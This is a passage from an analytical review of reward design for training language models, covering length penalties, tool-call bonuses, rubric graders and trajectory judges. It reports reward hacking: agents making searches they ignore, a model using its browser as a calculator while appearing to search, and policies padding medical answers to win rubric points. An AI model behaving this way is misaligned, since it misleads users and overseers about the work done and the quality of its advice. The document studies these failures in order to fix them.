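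Comparisons across different problems are weak evidence of whether the extra tokens help. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that wrong answers were generally much longer than right ones, but hard problems produce both long answers and mistakes. In the same study, training models to prefer shorter answers cut average length by 30% to 60% without a significant loss of accuracy, and most of the reduction came from wrong answers.

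Lee and colleagues' test results are more useful because they cover the same 500 problems at many stages of training. As the average length fell from over 5,000 tokens to about 2,800, accuracy stayed between 86% and 89%. At 1,600 to 1,800 tokens it was between 76% and 84%, and at about 1,000 or fewer it was below 70%. For this model on this test, averages above roughly 2,800 tokens did not improve accuracy.

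That is not a fixed requirement, since the policy trained with the adaptive bonus reached 88.4% with 2,134 tokens. How training removes tokens also matters. On OlympiadBench, a harder test, the adaptive policy averaged 5,177 tokens and solved 55.3% of the problems. The policy from the first run with the simple bonus averaged 4,767 tokens, only 8% fewer, but solved 33.2%.

The adaptive results also show how the need for reasoning varies with difficulty. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the policy used 79% fewer tokens than before training and was just as accurate. On the hardest, it used 53% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. That loss may be partly due to chance, because on a separate set of 1,324 hard problems accuracy rose slightly, from 76.4% to 78.1%, with 56% fewer tokens. Hard problems did need longer reasoning than easy ones, but far less than the model had been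 using. These results come from one small model working on math.

*Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) compared answers to the same question during training with a length penalty. At first, longer answers were less often right, so shortening them did little harm. As training continued, this correlation weakened and the penalty began to remove useful reasoning. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. These results are a good reason to ease the penalty as training goes on. The early correlation doesn't prove that extra tokens caused the mistakes, since a model may write more when it is stuck.

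Some researchers want to reward length instead. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) found that longer reasoning explored more possibilities (correlation above 0.96) and that accuracy rose as responses grew. But the share of the reasoning that explored new possibilities tended to fall, so each additional token contributed less. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes LASER-DE, a reward that gives a bonus to right answers below a length threshold and to wrong answers above it. The bonus for long wrong answers is meant to encourage longer attempts at problems that the policy hasn't solved.

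The reward in *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) first checks whether long reasoning helps on the particular question:

R = correct + d × (tokens / maximum tokens)

The value of d is +1 if long reasoning gave right answers more often than short reasoning on that question, −1 if short reasoning did better, and 0 if they tied. A wrong answer can't score higher than a right one, because the length term never exceeds 1. But where d is +1, every extra token raises the reward up to the maximum, even if half as many would have been enough. Comparing short and long reasoning provides some of the assurance that federal rules require before an agency buys a fixed amount of effort, but it doesn't establish how much reasoning is needed.

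## Tool calls that are rewarded or cost nothing

Besides generating tokens, an AI agent can search the web, run code or enlarge part of an image. A reward that adds points for these tool calls is like a markup on materials, while a reward based only on the outcome is like reimbursing materials at cost.

### A bonus for zooming in

*Diversity Over Frequency* has the clearest test of a tool bonus. The researchers used Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can zoom in on any part of them. They trained it on 1,200 questions about space and depth, such as which way a person is facing, and tested it on 3DSRBench, a set of 5,250 multiple-choice questions of the same kind. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% on 3DSRBench before this training.

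One version of the training used this reward:

R = correct + λ × correct × used tool

"Correct" and "used tool" are each 1 or 0, and λ is the size of the bonus. A correct answer earns the bonus if the policy zoomed in at least once, and a wrong answer earns nothing. The first call therefore adds λ to the reward for a correct answer, and later calls don't increase the bonus.

The researchers compared the bonus with four other ways of training the same model.

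| Training | Attempts using the tool, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Correctness plus tool bonus | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
| Correctness, tool banned | none | 58.1% |
| Correctness plus exploration term | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Exploration term, tool banned | none | 57.8% |

With the bonus, the policy zoomed in on every attempt but scored only 0.7 percentage points higher than with correctness alone, or about 37 questions out of 5,250. Even that gain is doubtful, because a language model matched each answer to one of the options, and people who checked a sample of its decisions disagreed with 6.25% of those for the bonus policy and 2.3% of those for the correctness-only policy.

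The bonus also hurt performance on CV-Bench-3D, a simpler test of depth perception. Accuracy fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5%, compared with 76.7% after correctness-only training.

The bonus's effect could spread to every question partly because of how GRPO and similar methods compare attempts. Suppose the policy answers an easy question correctly in all eight attempts and zooms in on four of them. Without the bonus, all eight attempts score 1, and the training program discards the group because equal scores provide no training signal. With the bonus, the four attempts that used the tool score slightly more. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1, however small λ is, so the policy is trained to use the tool even on questions where it makes no difference.

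The extra calls added little new information. Early in training, the bonus policy zoomed in about three times as often per question as the correctness-only policy, but the areas it chose in different attempts overlapped about as much (0.557 on average, compared with 0.554, where 1 means identical). Its written reasoning also became shorter as training went on. Wang and Huang's model of a limited effort budget predicts this kind of shift toward whatever the reward overweights.

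A second experiment used medical images and a wider choice of tools, including text recognition and object detection. The bonus again led the policy to almost always use tools. Accuracy was 47.2%, compared with 46.3% when only correctness was rewarded.

### Why banning the tool did harm

The tool seems to have helped, even though more zooming added little. The policy that never had it scored 1.1 points less than the correctness-only policy, which had almost stopped using it by the end. The researchers suggest that early tool calls exposed the policy to details that improved its reasoning, and that the improvement remained after the calls had mostly stopped.

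The exploration runs support this idea more strongly. The researchers added a term to the training objective that favors entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The weight on this term was

0.03 × (0.9 − entropy)

when entropy was below 0.9, and zero otherwise. The term encouraged the policy to vary its reasoning and look at more of the image, without paying it to use the tool. Accuracy reached 62.9%, even though tool use fell to 3%. Applying the term only during the first 60 training steps gave nearly the same result, 62.5%.

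The 62.9% is the best score during the run, while the 59.2% for correctness only is the level at which that run stopped improving. Comparing them therefore overstates the benefit of the exploration term. The comparison with the banned version is fairer, because its 57.8% is also a best score. The exploration term helped only when the policy could zoom in.

Some tool calls can therefore be useful during training even if they don't improve the current answer. A developer who penalizes tool calls from the start may discourage the ones the policy learns from.

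### Bonuses with limits

A developer who still wants to encourage tool use can restrict the bonus. *Diversity Over Frequency* tested a "curiosity" reward, which gives a bonus for tool use only while the policy's rate of tool use on a question is below a target, and penalizes calls beyond a set number. Tool use still rose to nearly 100% within 20 steps, and accuracy hardly improved. The formula alone doesn't explain the rise, since the bonus falls to zero once the rate reaches the target.

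Another option is to cap the number of calls that count. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained an agent to write research reports with a reward that included

0.1 × min(searches / 6, 1)

Here "searches" means all valid tool calls, including calls to open a page. Each of the first six adds about 0.017 to a total reward of at most 1, and later ones add nothing, to avoid rewarding excessive searching. Like a ceiling price, this cap leaves room for padding below the limit. A policy that needs two searches for a report can gain about 0.07 by making four more. Six searches may well be reasonable for a long report, but the formula rewards them whether or not they are.

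*ToolVision* (2026) instead limits the bonus to questions that seem to require a tool. Before the main training, the researchers measured how often the model answered each question correctly with and without tools. The bonus applies only to questions that the model got right with tools but rarely without them. A separate penalty applies to calls beyond a threshold. This is the most sensible of the three designs because it rewards tool use where there is evidence that it helps. But the measurements predate the main training, so the bonus may continue on questions that the model has since learned to answer without tools.

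A model may keep making tool calls after the reward for them is removed. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in two stages, with rewards for tool use only in the first. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five calls per question. When the first stage rewarded any tool call, useful or not, the model made many redundant calls.

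### Outcome-only training on math

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* describes training three sizes of Qwen2.5 on math problems with access to a Python interpreter, which runs short programs. The models were rewarded for correct final answers and got no bonus for tool calls. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem on the AIME contest.

Harder work could have justified some of that increase. To check, the researchers estimated how many calls a model might reasonably need. For each problem, they took the highest number of calls the model made in reaching a correct answer across 1,024 attempts, then averaged those numbers over the problems. The trained models exceeded this estimate at every model size.

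The paper states a simple condition for a worthwhile tool call:

gain in the chance of a right answer > (λ / reward for a right answer) × added cost

Here λ is the weight the reward gives to cost, which is zero in an outcome-only reward.

The researchers then continued training with a reward that weighed efficiency as well:

R = 1 − 0.05 × calls if the answer is right, and −1 if it is wrong

The penalty stops growing at 16 calls, so a right answer always scores at least 0.2 and never falls below a wrong one. Under this reward, a policy that is right 90% of the time without tools benefits from a first call only if the call raises its accuracy above about 92.3%. The extra search in the earlier example, which added only 0.1 percentage points, is no longer worthwhile. On a problem that the policy solves only 20% of the time, a first call needs to raise accuracy only above about 20.5%. The expected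 penalty is smaller on hard problems because it applies only when the policy succeeds.

The table gives accuracy on three tests, with the average number of tool-call rounds in parentheses.

| Model and reward | Grade-school math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, outcome only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, outcome and efficiency | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
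| 32B, outcome only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, outcome and efficiency | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The 66.7% cut in the smaller model's tool use is an average over these tests. On grade-school math, nearly all the calls disappeared and accuracy stayed the same, so most of them had been unnecessary. The evidence that accuracy held up is weaker on the contest problems. The smaller model's average across the three tests fell by 1.1 points, mainly because it got ten fewer of 240 attempts right on AIME 2024, which could be chance. The efficient models also had extra training, which may have hidden some of the accuracy lost to the penalty.

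Models also make unnecessary calls without outcome-only training. Qwen3-8B, which hadn't had this training, made an average of 2.2 calls on questions that it answered correctly without tools more than 90% of the time. The researchers think models make these calls because they underestimate what they know. They trained two models to prefer correct solutions with few calls over ones with many. One of them, ReTool-32B, used tools 82.8% less, and its accuracy rose by 3%. But training a model to prefer fewer calls should reduce them whatever the cause, so this doesn't establish that the model had misjudged its own knowledge.

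The paper also reports that tools made models worse at easy questions. On grade-school problems they usually solved, six leading models averaged 93.2% without tools and 86.4% with them. On problems they usually failed, tools raised accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%. The researchers seem to have sorted the problems using the same attempts that supplied the no-tool scores. If so, part of both changes would appear on any second test, even without tools, because a model's lucky successes and unlucky failures would not all repeat.

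### Why tool use rose in one study and collapsed in the other

Both main studies rewarded only correct answers, yet the image policy almost stopped using its tool and the math policy tripled its use. The image study measured the share of attempts with at least one call and the math study measured rounds of calls per problem, but this difference can't explain the contrast. The math study allowed at most 16 rounds, so its average of 6.8 means that at least 42% of attempts used the tool, compared with 2% in the image study.

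Model size and the training algorithm are also weak explanations. Both studies trained models with 7 billion parameters, and the math study found increases in a smaller and a larger model too. Both studies also used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide each answer's update by its length.

The most likely explanation is that the tools differed in how much they helped. A program can do a calculation in one step that a model might get wrong by hand. Zooming in helps less with a question about how objects relate across a whole scene, and it can draw attention to the wrong detail. Training on correct answers favors whichever approach succeeds more often. In *PRIOR* (2026), which studied tool use under outcome-only rewards, whether a model kept starting tool calls depended on whether they were more successful than answering without tools. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) also fits this pattern.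 Outcome-based training on Countdown, a number puzzle, raised tool use from less than one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy rose with it.

The models' earlier training may also have mattered. The math models had just been trained on worked examples with code, while Mini-o3 had been trained to search images for small details and was then given a different kind of question. *PRIOR* found that models fine-tuned on examples with different numbers of tool calls behaved very differently under the same outcome-only training, and that the heavier tool use learned from some examples did not always last.

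*Diversity Over Frequency* offers another hypothesis. Using the tool takes more steps and requires interpreting an additional image, so training may favor the simpler direct route. To guard against an ordinary length penalty, the researchers excluded attempts that ran out of turns instead of counting them as failures. They acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism.

These explanations are conjecture for this pair of studies, because neither tested its own model on the other's tasks. The difference between images and math is not a sufficient explanation by itself. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) trained a related image model with a similar zoom tool and an outcome-only reward, and the model's tool calls still corrected some mistakes. Adding a bonus of 0.1 for right answers that used the tool changed how often the model called it. But with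 or without the bonus, training reduced the mistakes the tool caused more than it increased the number the tool fixed.

An outcome-only reward therefore doesn't always produce padding. The amount of tool use depends on the task and the model's tendencies, so the developer has to measure it.

### Searches that the answer ignores

The number of tool calls does not show whether the policy used the results. In *Proof-of-Use* (2025), Ma, Huang and colleagues describe "tool-call hacking", in which an agent earns a high reward for correct answers and properly formatted calls while its reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. For example, an agent might search for a fact it already knows, ignore the results and answer correctly from memory, leaving a record that looks like research.

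The researchers limit the term to tools that retrieve information. If a program returns a wrong number, the mistake usually shows up in the answer, but the answer may not show that a web page was ignored.

The researchers retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools and the usual reward for format and correctness. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages it found. This suggests shallow research but doesn't prove that the agent ignored its search results. To test that more directly, the researchers replaced the text of the results with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and moved on. They say they saw this consistently but don't give a rate.

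The Proof-of-Use training method gives every retrieved document an identification number. After each tool call, the policy must label the results as helpful or unhelpful and, if they were helpful, cite the documents it relied on. The reward has three parts.

The first part checks the citations. A step scores +1 if the statement is in the right format, is internally consistent and cites documents that exist, and −1 otherwise. The check is easy to pass without reading anything, since any real document number will do.

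The second part tests whether the policy's judgment depends on the documents. If the policy called the results helpful, the training program replaces the cited text with text on an unrelated topic and asks again. The reward is

q − q′

where q is the probability of "helpful" with the real documents and q′ is the probability after the swap. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the policy earns 0.6. If it stays at 0.9, the policy earns nothing. When the policy called the results unhelpful, the program replaces one document with a relevant-sounding passage and rewards a rise in the probability of "helpful" instead. In the main experiments, the program makes one such test per attempt.

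This tests whether the policy's assessment of the documents depends on their content, but not whether its answer does. A policy could identify a useful page and still answer from memory. The relevant-sounding passage also need not be true, so the policy can earn reward for responding to invented evidence.

The third part covers the final answer. A judge checks whether the cited documents support it, and another score measures whether it is correct. Support has more weight early in training, but the weighting shifts toward correctness as the policy improves.

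Proof-of-Use agents did better than DeepResearcher and the other baselines on all seven question-answering tests when a language model graded the answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, Proof-of-Use scored 67.2% and the retrained DeepResearcher scored 61.7%. On a stricter measure of word overlap with the reference answer, an older system did better on three of the seven tests. Proof-of-Use also had the advantage of initial training on examples written by GPT-5. With that training alone, it scored only 45.5% on HotpotQA, so reward-based training contributed a lot, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the evidence tests from the other differences between the systems.

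Robustness to a useless tool is better evidence that the agent had learned to judge tool results. When the researchers added a tool unrelated to the task, the original DeepResearcher's score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the score for Proof-of-Use fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

### Charging for unnecessary calls

Proof-of-Use discourages searches that the policy ignores, but it rewards the policy for searching at least once, even when no search is needed. The total reward is the average of the three parts, and a policy that answers immediately gets zero for the first two. Late in training, when correctness carries nearly all the weight in the third part, a right answer from memory earns about one-third of a point. A right answer after one properly labeled search earns about two-thirds, plus whatever the swap test adds. Further searches don't raise the citation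 score, because it is an average over steps. Rewarding the first search does little harm on HotpotQA, where most questions call for some research, but it would encourage needless searches on simpler questions.

A necessity penalty addresses this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used

R = correct − 0.5 × unnecessary calls

GPT-5 Nano judges whether each call was necessary, based on the question, the type of tool and the policy's request to the tool. A call counts as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool. One unnecessary call subtracts half the value of a right answer from the score. With two, a right answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls.

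The researchers designed their experiment to produce unnecessary searches. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from Python. In some runs they added an irrelevant label, such as a line that looked like a web index entry, to every factual question, and then put the same label on math problems.

The label alone caused the model to search. On grade-school math, it searched on 40.1% of problems with the label and 0.9% without it. Training with the necessity penalty reduced both figures to 0.2%. Accuracy on the labeled problems was 92.8% with the penalty and 83.0% without it.

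These searches differ slightly from padding. The policy searched because it had learned to associate the label with searching, not because searching earned more on math problems, and the outcome-only reward did little to discourage it. The association also depended on how well the model had learned the task. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on math stayed flat. When the researchers instead attached labels suggesting Python to the math problems, Python calls on factual questions did not increase similarly. The wording of the labels mattered too, since labels resembling code had little effect when attached to the factual questions.

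The evidence for the penalty is narrow. Each result comes from a single 30-step training run. More importantly, the tests with the penalty used math problems, where web search has no value, so they don't show whether the penalty also discourages searches that the policy needs. The judge's standard creates that risk because a weak policy may need a tool for something that a "competent model" can do unaided, and because the judge's instructions class double-checking as unnecessary. Much like the official who refused to pay for expediters in the First World War, the judge has to decide whether a tool call was worthwhile without knowing how the job would have gone without it.

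The table compares the necessity penalty with Proof-of-Use and with the flat charge of 0.05 per call in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*.

| Type of search | Flat charge | Necessity penalty | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed, and the policy uses the result | Charged if the answer is right | No charge | Rewarded |
| Needed, but the policy ignores the result | Charged if the answer is right | No charge | Rewarded less |
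| Not needed, but the policy uses the result | Charged if the answer is right | Charged | Rewarded |
| Not needed, and the policy ignores the result | Charged if the answer is right | Charged | Rewarded less |

A flat penalty is the simplest to apply and needs no judge, but the developer has to choose a size that suits the task. The necessity penalty makes finer distinctions but depends on the judge's accuracy. Proof-of-Use is most useful where the developer wants an answer based on sources even if the policy could answer without them, as in a report that readers need to check. For ordinary questions, a developer could combine its swap test with a penalty for unnecessary calls and drop the reward for the search itself.

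### Calculator hacking

Misleading tool calls have also appeared in a widely used product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes "calculator hacking", which OpenAI first saw in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. The paper classes this as reward hacking but doesn't explain how the model came to do it.

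The paper is mainly about a method for predicting such behavior before a model is released. OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another model then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of unwanted behavior. A test after GPT-5.1's release showed that the method would have revealed calculator hacking beforehand.

It was much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2, the largest error among the 20 categories. The forecast implied a large drop from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled, so assuming no change would have been more accurate.

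Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. They checked this by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own conversations, which removed differences in what users asked. They suspect the main problem was a difference in the system that generated the replies, which they have since fixed. This explains the poor forecast but doesn't explain the behavior or its increase.

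## Graders that credit visible work in reports and trajectories

In calculator hacking, the model's record looked like research although the model had only done arithmetic. Such a record earns reward only if the grader accepts it without checking. This is more likely on tasks where no program can check the result, such as medical advice and research reports. The grader then has to infer quality from what it can see. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and model judges.

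Many developers try to make this kind of grading stricter by giving the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the task. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met instead of forming a single impression of quality.

### How extra material raises a rubric score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard formula:

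score = (points for wanted features that are present + points for unwanted features that are absent) / total points

The score runs from 0 to 1 and serves as the reward in training.

Suppose someone writes that they have twisted an ankle and can't put any weight on it. A made-up rubric for the reply has five criteria worth 10 points in total. The table shows the scores for a short reply and two padded ones.

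| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Padded reply | Padded reply without the key advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to have the ankle examined today | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Says not to walk on it | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names three painkillers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explains how to use ice | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds that it does not replace a doctor | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |

Both padded replies give a wrong dose for one of the painkillers, but they lose no points for it because no criterion covers doses. The second padded reply also leaves out the most important advice, yet it scores one point higher than the short reply because its extras earn more points than that advice would have.

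A criterion for errors would help only a little. If a reply with no false statements got one more point, the first padded reply would still beat the short one by 10 points to 7. Once the padded reply had lost that point, further mistakes would not lower its score.

### Rubrics that mostly reward presence

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from the public collection RubricHub to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer medical questions. They then sorted the criteria for 500 questions by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the points, criteria about what an answer should avoid carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. They suggest that it is easy to list the facts an answer should contain but hard to list all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or wrong.

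| Type of criterion | Share of points | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific factual statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
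| Other things to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All avoidance criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The largest gains were in disclaimers and mentions of a topic, which require the least medical knowledge. The small decline in the avoidance criteria came from rules about what an answer must not contain, while the criteria on errors improved slightly.

Over the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, so that hard questions would not distort the results. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect did not rise with the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests longer answers had more mistakes mainly because they had more claims.

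A panel of three leading models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubrics and once without. On the 432 questions where both comparisons had a clear majority, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 373 with the rubrics, but the original's on 355 without them. The trained model's answers scored higher for completeness, but their overall rating fell from 4.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

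The judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length either. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to base the accuracy rating on the number of false claims, so an answer twice as long with the same error rate would get a lower accuracy rating. Counting false claims is reasonable for medical advice, where each one can do harm.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that these results are correlational. They did not train a second model on rubrics that give more weight to avoidance, which would test the explanation directly. They repeated the analysis on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where presence criteria carry 76.1% of the points. Answers grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. But the model had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics, so the smaller effect doesn't establish that a more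 balanced rubric would prevent the problem.

A weak judge rewards appearances more. When GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, graded the medical training, the answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. The three stronger judges also assessed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous check. They unanimously rejected 39% of these by weight early in training and 65% by the end. When a better judge graded the training, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

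Both judges made similar mistakes. They sometimes gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, or assumed it had made a point that it never stated. They also sometimes accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of what the criterion required. All of these mistakes favor a policy that touches on many subjects over one that covers a few properly.

### Why shortening the answers was not enough

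*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether limiting length would solve the problem, using Qwen3-4B, another small model, and two measures from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, much like those in the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to judge whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

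Training on ordinary rubrics raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test had almost no effect on the reward.

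Halving the maximum answer length during training made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1, so a moderate cut in length isn't a remedy. Length may still be part of the problem, because the original training had made answers about four times as long as the untrained model's, and the shortened ones were still more than twice as long.

The proposed remedy is a protocol-level rubric, which awards points for groups of criteria. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match the stages of a medical consultation, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care.

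In the ankle example, one group, worth 6 points, could hold the two criteria about having the ankle examined and not walking on it, and another, worth 4, could hold the three extras. The short reply would still earn 6. The padded reply without the key advice would fail the first group and earn only 4. A failure clause about unsafe doses would take away those 4 points too.

Grouping also changes which criteria are worth pursuing. If the criteria succeed or fail independently, the gain from meeting one more is

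points for the whole group × chance that the answer meets all the others in the group

Suppose a group of four criteria, worth one point each, earns credit only if all four are met. If the policy meets each of the other three half the time, meeting the fourth adds an average of 4 × 0.125, or half a point, compared with a full point when each criterion is scored separately. If it meets each of the others 90% of the time, meeting the fourth adds about 2.9 points. The policy therefore gains more by finishing a nearly complete group than by collecting easy points across several groups.

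The table shows the results for the main versions of the reward.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate points for each criterion | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Separate points, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

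Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost in training. Removing the failure clauses from the full method lowered the score by only 2.3 points. This suggests that, in medicine, crediting each criterion separately did more harm than the lack of penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasize. Asking the judge for one overall score on the same list worked as well as the full method, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be essential.

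None of these rewards restored appropriateness to its starting level. The protocol-level rubric still adds up points across groups, and the model trained with it wrote answers averaging 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. The researchers describe the remaining loss as a trade-off, since the untrained model gave cautious answers that covered little. But a version trained to imitate example answers scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about 35 for coverage, so coverage could improve without this loss, although that version's score on a science test fell.

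The harm also depended on the subject. Ordinary rubric training cut appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, naming an item did not detectably raise the score, because the criteria required real work such as deriving a threshold energy. The science policy could still earn points by adding correct material that nobody had requested.

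### Longer exam answers that earned no premium

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) got a more favorable result with exam questions. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using the official answer and scoring rules wherever the exam board had published them.

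Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with a typical rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. But the model that wrote longer answers didn't score higher overall. One model's answers averaged about 230 characters and scored 0.875 out of 1 on average, while the other's averaged about 520 characters and scored 0.868. Lin concludes that the judges were rewarding completeness rather than length. An answer that covers more of the required points is usually longer, but using more words to make the same points doesn't raise the score.

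This explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to settle it. If the wordier model's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have made the averages equal. A firmer test would rewrite the same answer at different lengths, as Fein and colleagues did with math solutions. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu et al., 2025) supports part of Lin's account, since its experiments found that length influences judges through the amount of information in an answer.

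The reliability of the grading depended mostly on the official answer. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers rather than between judges. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept any official answer, and reliability was 0.89, compared with 0.88 with the full rubric. When Lin removed the official answer too, the judges had to work out for themselves what a good answer would contain, and reliability fell to 0.63 while scores rose by 0.074.

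Lin's results are consistent with the damage from rubric training. A judge with an official answer can check an answer's claims against it, whereas many RubricHub criteria require only that an answer cover a topic or include a disclaimer. The exam answers also came from models that had not trained against these judges, so their length reflected ordinary writing habits. A judge that gives too much credit for irrelevant lists can still grade ordinary answers well if few of them contain such lists. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can make these lists common.

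*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on the mix of answers in the test. The judges in the study compared answers about images and tended to favor the more informative one. In the original test, informativeness was misleading in 32% of the comparisons, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the same judges did only slightly better than guessing, because favoring the more informative answer no longer helped.

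Research reports are harder to grade than exam answers because there is rarely an official answer to compare them with. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to supply something close to one in *DEER*. For each of 50 report-writing tasks, an expert in the field lists what an adequate report should contain. A judge uses this list along with 101 fixed rubric items. Some items cover whether a required component is present, and others cover how well the report handles it.

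A separate program breaks the report into claims and compares them with their sources. It also checks sentences without a citation that depend on an earlier one. An unsupported claim can therefore count against the report instead of just making it look thorough. The judge still has to catch padding with true but irrelevant facts.

### Judges that see the whole trajectory

A trajectory contains more visible work than a finished report because it includes every search, failed attempt and explanation. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could pick the better of two trajectories for the same task. One part used 275 pairs in which the available tools were irrelevant or the necessary ones were missing.

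The researchers report an "effort bias" in this part. Judges often marked down an efficient, direct answer and preferred an agent that had made unnecessary tool calls. In another part, where something had gone wrong during the task, judges tended to credit an agent for trying again even when it only repeated the failed call. The researchers drew both findings from reading the judges' mistakes and don't report how often either error occurred.

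The table gives the accuracy of several judges on these two parts. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Tools irrelevant or missing | Recovery from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 69.4% |
| Qwen-Plus | 63.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 52.6% | 58.8% |

These scores don't isolate effort bias. The worse trajectory in a pair might contain needless calls, a refusal of a reasonable request, or a claim about a tool call that never happened. A simple preference for length also probably doesn't explain the errors in the first column, since the better trajectories averaged 1,363 tokens and the worse ones 1,358. A more direct test is to add redundant steps to a trajectory without changing its result, so any increase in the score must come from the extra steps.

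A judge that favored long trajectories would often favor failures. *WorldBench* (2026) tested nine models as agents in several languages and found that success generally became less common as the number of actions rose. Weaker models in particular often took many steps without reaching a valid result. Hard tasks probably explain some of this, as with long reasoning.

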